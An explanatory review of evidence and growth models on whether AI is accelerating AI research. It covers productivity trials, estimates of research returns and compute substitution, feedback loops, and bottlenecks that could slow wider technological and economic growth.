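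Anthropic reported its own figure, but there is some outside evidence on OpenAI. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and focused on 41 people with official permission to edit it. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the share of working days on which they merged code it classes as very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% in the second quarter of 2026. This is a sign that AI helped, but a growing project might need larger changes anyway. Codex is also a commercial product, so its code is a poor guide to how much research OpenAI does.

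The best evidence on whether AI saves programmers time comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to reduce the time they needed by 24% and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%.

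The tools in that trial are well out of date, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. In a follow-up using AI from late 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for programmers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have benefited most from AI were less likely to be in the study. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many programmers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task harder to interpret.

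Other methods give much larger numbers. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined records of seven technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code. It estimated that they finished their AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster than they would have without AI. Its author treats this as a rough upper limit on the speedup from AI and thinks the real figure is substantially lower. For example, if someone uses AI to build in one hour a chart that would have taken ten hours by hand, and the chart wasn't worth making by hand, the tenfold saving greatly overstates the benefit.

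For this reason, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had increased the value of their work and how much faster it had made them. According to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, the median answers were a 3-fold increase in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, according to the same article, so enthusiastic users of AI may be heavily overrepresented. The answers are also self-reported, and only 71 of the 349 respondents were researchers.

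None of these studies measures additional research progress. A company could write more code and save time but still wait for the same experiments to finish on the same chips. If AI had greatly increased the pace of research, we might expect its capabilities to improve faster. In simulations, Ho, Denain and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the rate of improvement within two or three months. But their method also produced false positives in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration.

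Even a real acceleration would not show that AI had caused it. Capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, and Ho, Denain and colleagues think the spread of reasoning models is a likely explanation for the faster progress after September of that year. A new training method, such as the one used for reasoning models, would raise benchmark scores by the same amount whether people or AI systems had thought of it.

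## Would automated AI research speed itself up?

We can't yet tell from benchmark scores whether AI has sped up AI research, so economists have asked what would happen if AI did most or all of that research. Their work builds on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), in which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which automation makes growth accelerate.

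### When software does all the research

In the simplest case, AI systems do all the research on AI software, and they run on a fixed stock of chips. Let A be algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort R rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the idea production function gives a growth rate of

g = c·A^(λ−β),

where c is a constant. Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, which is the familiar condition that r exceeds 1. Growth slows if r is below 1 and stays steady if r is exactly 1.

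The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if λ were 1 and the first doubling took six months. Ten doublings multiply efficiency roughly a thousandfold.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 8 days | 1.7 years |

Progress could speed up a lot at first even if r is below 1. In their report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that soon after full automation, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then jump whatever r is, because r determines only whether the faster pace keeps rising or fades.

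The equation also assumes that every improvement takes effect at once. Because training a frontier model can take months, the eight-day doubling in the last row could not happen unless training became much faster too. Eth and Davidson think it could, because a company can use better algorithms to shorten its training runs. That would leave less of the efficiency gain for making the models more capable.

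Aghion, Jones and Jones treat full automation as very important, because even a few essential tasks left to people would eventually become a bottleneck.

### Estimates of r for AI software

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. The compute needed to train image-recognition systems to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The halving time was four to six months for translation and 25 days for the video game Dota, though the Dota figure covers a short period.

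For language models, they cite an estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight months, which leaves out gains from post-training. They also cite an informal estimate that the cost of running a model of given quality has halved every 3.6 months since late 2021, but part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They choose an efficiency doubling time between the two, about six months. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, or doubled every ten months. If staff is a good measure of research effort, r is about 10/6, or 1.7.

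*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares Eth and Davidson's range with estimates by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
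| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Efficiency also leaves out new abilities, which would raise r if they were counted. Eth and Davidson think these abilities may have contributed more to software progress than efficiency did. But AI may be an unusually favourable field at an unusually favourable time. Eth and Davidson cite a study of algorithms in general that found close to half of the families it examined had hardly improved in several decades.

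A more serious problem is that AI companies also ran far more experiments as their research staff grew. Dividing progress by the growth in staff attributes to researchers any progress that came from the extra experiments.

### If experiments need chips

How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. A larger team might design its experiments better, or learn as much from small ones. But researchers eventually have to test an idea, and some ideas are expensive to test. Economists measure this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company raises its compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. A common formula for research effort is

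F = (γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where K is compute for experiments, L is labour by people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose compute and labour start at equal levels with equal weights, and then labour grows while compute stays fixed.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 0.5 | × 2.0 | × 2 |
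| 0.8 | × 5.3 | × 16 |
| 1 | × 10 | None |
| 2.58 | × 35 | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case means for self-improvement. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. If σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can accelerate without limit only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case a fixed team of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

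The middle case is enough to reverse the conclusion from the staff figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model, and another that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If labour is a third of research effort and compute is the rest, total effort has grown about 2.9-fold a year, and r falls from 1.7 to about 1.3. With compute fixed, better AI can increase only the labour third, so the number to compare with 1 is a third of r, or about 0.43.

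A σ below 1 is not always a serious obstacle. At a σ of 0.8, the ceiling is 16 times the original research effort, and at 0.9 it is about 500 times. Progress could accelerate for some time before it neared such a ceiling, and it might change the world a great deal on the way.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, one per company for each year with data. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose proportionally even more. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

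Another version of the estimate assumes that researchers need a certain number of experiments close in size to the leading models, rather than a certain amount of compute. Those models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so the price of such an experiment rose relative to wages. Yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers could not easily substitute for them. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

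Both estimates have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, though the two figures may define research differently. If the true ratio changed over the decade, neither value of σ is reliable.

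The higher estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. Adding the size of the leading models to the calculation also changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Companies may have bought more compute because larger models worked better, not because chips were cheap. If so, their purchases are weak evidence about substitution.

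Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. This helps if researchers need experiments of a fixed size, but not if they need experiments close to the frontier, because the same algorithms also improve the leading model. Better extrapolation from small experiments to large models would help. AI systems might be much better at this than people, but nobody can infer that from the past behaviour of human teams.

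### How strong is the loop today?

The condition that r exceeds 1 applies after full automation, while today's AI systems do only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this partly automated stage, in a version of their analysis dated September 2026. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1.

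They set the return to research at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across models, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) is associated with a score 6.5 points higher. They assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e has the same effect, so doubling efficiency would add about 4.5 points.

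Each index point of capability therefore has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Suppose a new model scores one point higher and raises research effort by 15%. With a return of 1, efficiency eventually rises by 15% as well, which adds roughly one more point (0.15 × 6.5), so each gain leads to another of the same size. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

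Studies of AI tools don't measure this response directly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, which would be a response of

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09 per point.

This is well below 0.15, and Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. The figures also aren't quite comparable, because the staff were describing their work with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

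The three numbers multiply to 0.56. Because this is below 1, the loop can't sustain itself, but it does amplify outside improvements. If the responses stay constant, an outside improvement worth one point eventually leads to a total gain of about 2.3 points (1/(1 − 0.56)). The table shows how the result changes when one input changes and the others don't.

| Change | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
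| None | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |
| Research effort grows twofold a year, not threefold | 0.89 |
| Efficiency adds a third more index points | 0.75 |
| The uplift is twofold, not fourfold | 0.28 |
| The uplift applies only to labour, a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| The whole uplift came with the last 8 points, not all 16 | 1.13 |

Anson Ho's own best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. That assumption alone puts the loop above 1, but combining it with a labour share of one third brings the loop down to 0.39. The calculation therefore can't establish whether AI is above or below the threshold. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

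The last row of the table shows why an average over 16 points may mislead. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite a test of research decisions in which Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that its researchers find the agents increasingly useful.

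The feedback loop would strengthen if companies spent a larger share of their research budgets on running AI systems. Under some simplifying assumptions, the response of research effort to capability equals that share multiplied by γ, which measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Cunningham and colleagues derive values of γ between 0.15 and 0.3 from a 2023 study. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI systems to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall just short. The study is old, and they have almost no data on what companies spend. Still, the calculation suggests that the threshold is a long way off for a company that spends most of its research budget on salaries and experiments.

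Research that reduces the computing power needed to run AI systems adds another feedback loop, because the same chips can then run more of them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that bears on how much those extra systems would achieve. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Human work on this problem costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents made cheap progress at first, but it roughly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about agents in general.

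### Easy gains and hard ones

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. Let h be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. The share still undiscovered is

h·e^(−pH − qM) + (1 − h)·e^(−pH),

where H is spending on people, M is spending on agents, and p and q are the rates at which people and agents find improvements.

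Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast as people do, with p = 0.1 and q = 1. After one unit of spending, agents alone leave 75% of all the improvements undiscovered, and people alone leave 90%. After five units, each leaves about 60%. After ten, people leave 37%, but agents still leave 60% because they have run out of improvements they can find.

A fixed generation of agents therefore produces a jump in progress instead of a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026 agents could find improvements worth between a week and a month of professional work, but running them twice would not double that. The next generation can find harder improvements, so progress jumps again. Whether the process sustains itself depends on how many improvements are only slightly too hard for the current agents. If there are plenty, each generation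 can build a much better successor, but if the next useful idea is much harder to find, progress has to wait for a person to find it.

The NanoGPT competition illustrates the difference between easy and hard improvements. Since May 2024, competitors have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. A person contributed a new optimiser (a method for adjusting a model during training) called Muon, which cut the time by 21%. Other developers now use it in very large models. Two of the improvements that AI systems helped find saved about 1% each. One replaced code with faster library routines, and the other combined two operations so that the chip no longer had to write intermediate results to memory. In another project, an agent tried about 700 changes to a similar program in two days and kept about 20, which together made training roughly 11% faster.

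This evidence fits the model, but it comes from agents available by early 2026 and from one kind of problem. The model implies that later agents will find things these ones missed, so it is hard to refute with results from a single point in time. Overall progress could also look smooth whether or not the model is right, because companies release new AI models often, people keep making discoveries that agents can build on, and agents help people as well as working alone. A better test is to run several generations of agents on the same problem and see how far each gets before it stops.

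If AI improves some parts of research much more than others, the overall gain can be limited. Suppose two stages of training each use half of the compute, and AI makes only one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls to 50.5% of its original level, so training becomes about twice as efficient, and further work on the improved stage would save almost no more compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with problems where researchers can check an answer with little compute, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model, where a proper test may need a large training run.

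They make a similar distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. The feedback loop requires only that AI gets better at improving algorithms. It could become superhuman at this and at other tasks with quick, clear feedback, such as coding and parts of mathematics, while improving much more slowly at managing a hospital or judging which research question matters. AI research would then accelerate more than anything else. Narrow progress might eventually produce broad progress, for example if an automated researcher discovered an algorithm that learns from very little data. But a forecaster who sees AI research accelerating can't assume that all AI abilities are improving at the same pace.

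### More copies or better ones?

In the standard growth model, enough weak researchers can do the work of an excellent one. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this is implausible, because it implies that enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

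Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much output a unit of compute produces on those tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a company has more and more automated researchers, but their progress is limited by how fast people finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same number of automated researchers has to cover more tasks, so each task gets less of their time.

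Tadepalli estimates the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86. The result is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the range of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate how much more work AI can do as the horizon grows. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The estimated return on capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

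Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range for each input. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. The 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

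The finding that capability is probably not the limit depends on the strong assumption that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining work. Five more doublings would then leave people with about 1% of what they do now, and at the pace since 2023, that would take less than two years. METR's tasks have clear goals and a known way to score the result, whereas much of a researcher's work is deciding what to try. If those decisions don't become easier to automate as the horizon grows, the return on capability could be far lower than 3.45.

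The model also leaves out experiments and training runs, since all of its compute goes to running automated researchers. The 49% therefore doesn't account for the possibility that experiments hold progress back, which was the main concern in Whitfill and Wu's work. The problem with staff numbers also remains, because the model attributes all growth in efficiency to researchers.

### When chips and money join the loop

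All of these calculations hold the stock of chips fixed. But AI could also help engineers design better chips, and income from AI could pay for more of them. Davidson and colleagues show that several feedback loops can together sustain an acceleration even when none could do so alone.

In a hypothetical economy with two sectors, software and chips, a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software improvement by 0.6% and the rate of chip improvement by 0.5%. A 1% improvement in chips raises both rates by 0.5%. Each sector's effect on itself is below 1, so each would slow down if the other stood still. Together they accelerate if the product of their effects on each other (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) is larger than the product of the amounts by which their effects on themselves fall short of 1 (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20), as it is here. With more than two sectors, growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue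 of the table of all these effects, a measure of their combined strength, is above 1.

Higher economic output creates another feedback loop by paying for more research and more computers. In standard growth models, growth tends to become explosive once AI can replace workers, but *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) warns that growth also depends on institutions, so adding labour may not be enough.

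For a single AI company, the loop also includes revenue. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the leading score on Epoch's index has risen by about 15 points a year. If better models caused all of that revenue growth, each point raised revenue by about 7%. In their model, spending the extra revenue on training compute would add about 0.07 × 6.5, or 0.48, to the loop. Adding the 0.56 from research gives 1.04, just above the threshold.

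The assumptions behind this result favor the loop. The calculation assumes the fourfold uplift is correct, and it attributes to better models sales that came from advertising or from customers slowly learning what AI can do. Companies also pay for most of their computers with investors' money, not revenue, so spending can rise or fall with investors' expectations. And revenue can't triple every year for long, because it would soon exceed the output of the whole economy. But the calculation shows that a research loop too weak to sustain itself could still be part of a larger loop that does.

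Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds, based on judgement, that each feedback loop could keep progress accelerating by itself once AI does the research: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, because new chips need factories and power, while a company can copy software immediately. Political opposition could slow them further. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

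### Disputed numbers and disputed equations

Some of these disagreements are about the values of numbers that appear in everyone's equations. Two forecasters can agree completely about how AI progress works and still reach opposite conclusions because one assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and the other assumes tenfold. Different estimates of how fast research effort has grown, how much AI raises a researcher's output, and how much revenue a better model brings in can have the same effect. Better measurements would narrow all of these disputes. In several calculations, the strength of the feedback loop is close enough to 1 that modestly better measurements could settle whether it is above or below 1.

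Other disagreements are about which equation is right. Whitfill and Wu got estimates of 2.58 and −0.10 from the same 27 observations by changing what counts as an experiment. The gap between them is far larger than the statistical error in either one. More data of the same kind would make both estimates more precise without showing which to believe. To choose between them, researchers would have to find out how well small experiments predict results in large models.

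The standard model also describes the state of knowledge with a single number, A. Cunningham and Shetty need two, because two equally efficient algorithms differ if agents have already found the easy improvements to one and only people have worked on the other. Tadepalli rejects the assumption that more copies of an AI can substitute for greater ability. And if the benefit of better algorithms depends on growing compute, as some of the evidence on past progress suggests, efficiency gains measured while compute was growing can't simply be applied when compute is fixed. For any of these reasons, a forecaster who knew r exactly could still be wrong about whether AI research would speed itself up.

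The dispute about σ is partly of both kinds. Whether σ is 0.8 or 1.2 determines whether growth can accelerate forever, but it matters much less in the first few years, when research effort is still far below any ceiling. Whether AI could make a decade's worth of progress in one year depends more on the shape of the curve over that range than on its ultimate limit. Simulations like Tadepalli's can show how much the answer varies with the parameter values, but they account for the chance that the equation is wrong only if someone runs them with several equations.

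## Would faster AI progress speed up the rest of technology?

Even if AI research speeds itself up, other technology may not speed up too. An AI company can often test a new algorithm within days, while a drug company may have to follow patients for years to test a drug. Some forecasters think an enormous increase in thinking by AI would overcome most of these delays, and others think the delays would limit how fast technology advances.

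### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the effect would be large. They start from the point when AI contributes as much thinking to research as all human researchers together, which they consider likely within two decades. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer enlarge their training runs by then, and AI does not accelerate its own development. But each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running AI systems doubles. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, while the number of human researchers grows about 4% a year.

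MacAskill and Moorhouse put this growth into the idea production function with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, one of the pairs of values that fit steady past growth of 1.25% a year. In their model, technology then improves about 50-fold in ten years, which would take more than 300 years at that past rate. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require only about a thousandfold increase in research.

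The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. In every row, AI thinking grows fivefold a year for ten years. For the first row, solving the equation continuously gives a slightly lower figure than theirs.

| Assumption | Years of ordinary progress in a decade |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 | 280 |
| λ = 0.2, β = 0.64 | 58 |
| As in the first row, but physical inputs stay fixed and thinking has 70% of the weight in research | 170 |
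| The same, with a weight of 30% on thinking | 46 |
| A weight of 70% on thinking, but physical inputs are hard to replace (σ = 0.5) | 18 |
| Growth rises with the logarithm of research, and ideas do not get harder to find | 70 |
| The same, but ideas do get harder to find (β = 2.4) | 38 |

The first two rows fit past growth equally well, but one implies almost three centuries of progress in the decade and the other about half a century.

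The third row follows a version that MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves consider. They take the 70% from the share of American research spending that goes to labour, and conclude that physical constraints would mean perhaps ten times as much thinking is required. But that version sets σ, the elasticity of substitution, to 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If σ is 0.5, research effort can never rise above 3.3 times its starting level, and the decade produces only 18 years of progress. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade depends more on the assumed value of σ than on how fast AI research grows.

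The logarithmic version represents a world where AI researchers first do all the work they can in parallel, then increasingly have to wait for experiments that must happen one after another. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a ten-million-fold increase in research would raise growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. They accept that the case for a tenfold speed-up is then no longer clear, especially since this version leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Growth also reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade, when the increase in research is complete, and averages about half that over the whole decade.

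Even the slowest of these cases is faster than ordinary progress. But they all assume that AI can do all the thinking in research, so none of them includes a delay from work that only people can do.

### Weak links

Charles Jones expects a much slower response. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so that the scarcest task limits the total. For two tasks and a σ of 0.5, the formula is

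Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the speeds at which the economy can do each task. If both are 1, output is 0.5, and if a machine makes the first task instant, output only doubles to 1. By the same arithmetic, if software accounts for 2% of an economy's spending, unlimited free software makes that economy only about 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti used this model to study past growth in the United States. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks rather than from improving machines at tasks they already did. If automation had stopped in 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between then and 2023 would not have happened. That figure depends on knowing which tasks were automated each year. No official statistics record this, so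 they asked ChatGPT to research it, a step they call "heroic".

The paper, which is marked as preliminary, then extends its model into the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes in the model head to infinity around 2060. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor puts growth in the paper's fastest scenario at 13% a year by 2040, but he expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

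Weak links therefore delay explosive growth in this model without ruling it out. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that the vast majority of them must be automated before growth accelerates. How long that takes depends on whether companies can aim their efforts at the weakest links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that they can't in the model, because each new idea improves tasks across the whole economy, whereas real companies have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding them up. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that investors could expand, and no way for AI to speed up AI research in particular. Coey concedes that suggesting such additions is far easier than building a model that contains them.

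Benjamin Jones applies the same reasoning to research itself. About a third of research spending goes on machines, materials and buildings rather than labour. If AI did half of this non-labour work and became infinitely good at it, progress would speed up by only 44%. Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. The table shows the maximum speed-up if AI were infinitely productive at every task it took over.

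| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4× |
| 50% | 9× |
| 90% | 225× |

These figures again assume a σ of 0.5. Benjamin Jones bases this on a study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, where the typical value was about 0.5. But the study compared teams whose members differed in ability, not AI systems with laboratories, and a weak co-author may hold back a paper for different reasons than a slow experiment does. Jones also draws on his own experience. His computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but the understanding of economics has not advanced nearly as much.

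He also describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields then hold back the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree about the second bottleneck. They argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could produce a century's worth of progress in a decade even if medicine did not advance.

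The two views imply different measures of progress. Suppose productivity normally grows 1.8% a year, and AI raises that to 18% in half of the economy while the other half stays at 1.8%. After ten years, the fast half has made 100 years of ordinary progress and the slow half 10, for an average of 55. But if the outputs of the two halves are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output grows 6.9% a year in the first decade, which amounts to only 38 years of ordinary progress. Growth then falls to 3.2% a year in the second decade and 2.1% in the third, because the fast half's output becomes so cheap that it makes up little of total spending. The fastest fields are probably the most relevant to the risk of new weapons, and the slowest to forecasts of living standards.

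### Objections and replies

In their 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu discussed what would happen if AI could do most or all of the work people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy gave it a 10 to 20% chance and Besiroglu 65%. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Besiroglu and Ege Erdil set the threshold at 30% a year. They reviewed nine objections and concluded that explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if such AI arrived.

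Clancy argues that automation has been going on for a century without speeding up growth. Suppose machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, and the people they replace move to the remaining tasks. If ideas also become harder to find, so that each task needs 1% more work every year, the two effects cancel and growth stays steady. Growth would become explosive only if automation became much faster or eventually covered every task.

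Erdil and Besiroglu reply that partial automation could still raise output enormously. If people still have to do 10% of tasks and σ is 0.5, output could rise 100-fold. It would rise tenfold because the automated tasks no longer limit output, and tenfold again because the whole workforce would move into the remaining tasks. Even if people keep 25% of tasks and σ is only a third, output could rise eightfold. These figures assume practically unlimited AI labour. At the time, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, so companies would first have to make many more chips.

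Their 100-fold gain comes from the same kind of formula as Benjamin Jones's table. The optimists and the sceptics largely agree on how to calculate the effect of bottlenecks, but disagree about how many tasks people will still do and for how long. The same total gain can produce explosive growth or a strong boom like earlier ones, depending on how long it takes to arrive.

| Total rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
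|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 23% a year | 11% a year | 5% a year |
| 100-fold | 58% a year | 26% a year | 12% a year |

Besiroglu expects the change to be fast because an AI system that can do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once, whereas earlier machines each automated a small part of production and forced companies to reorganise everything around them. Clancy answered that the computing power used to train AI had already grown 100-million-fold in a decade without economic growth speeding up. That is weak evidence, because most AI systems before 2023 could do very little paid work. But Besiroglu's argument assumes that AI will be able to do nearly everything, and Clancy argues that the last few tasks may take a long time to automate.

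Many of those tasks are physical. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a robot able to replace a worker on $50,000 a year could work about five times as many hours, and so be worth $250,000 a year to its owner. If it cost $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in less than six months. Investors would then build robots as fast as they could. This is a good reason to expect rapid expansion once such robots exist, but we can't use it to predict when engineers will make one good enough to replace the worker.

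Clancy points out that research needs time for physical experiments as well as thought. Crops have to grow, diseases have to progress, and engineers have to build rockets before they can test them. Besiroglu replies that richer and better-informed researchers could run many experiments at once. A company could launch dozens of rocket designs together, instead of launching one, studying the failure and launching another a year later.

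Running experiments in parallel can save a lot of time, but it requires more experiments. Suppose a researcher needs to find which of 1,024 doses is the lowest that works. Testing one dose at a time and halving the range after each result takes ten rounds. Running 31 tests in each round takes only two rounds, which is a fifth of the time but about six times as many tests. Doing it all in one round takes 1,023 tests. Parallel experiments therefore help most when each one is cheap. They can't shorten a single round, so a trial that measures five-year survival still takes five years unless researchers find a reliable earlier sign of success.

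Besiroglu thinks AI could make some experiments unnecessary, for example by predicting which drugs are toxic or simulating how a car or a chip will behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse think simulation could also replace some experiments in materials science, robotics and synthetic biology. Their best example is AlphaFold, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. They estimate that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to do what AlphaFold did in one year.

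Clancy considers these hopes speculative. Benjamin Jones draws the opposite lesson from AlphaFold, because finding a protein's shape is one step in designing a drug, and an immense improvement in that step hasn't made the whole process much faster. Both accounts can be true. AlphaFold shows that AI can replace a slow laboratory method when there is plenty of good data to learn from, as there was for protein shapes. Nobody has comparable data on what most untested drugs do in a human body, and collecting it would take experiments.

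Clancy lists regulations that would slow AI's effects, including drug approval, planning permission, environmental reviews and professional licences. Such rules can cause delays even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key American meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

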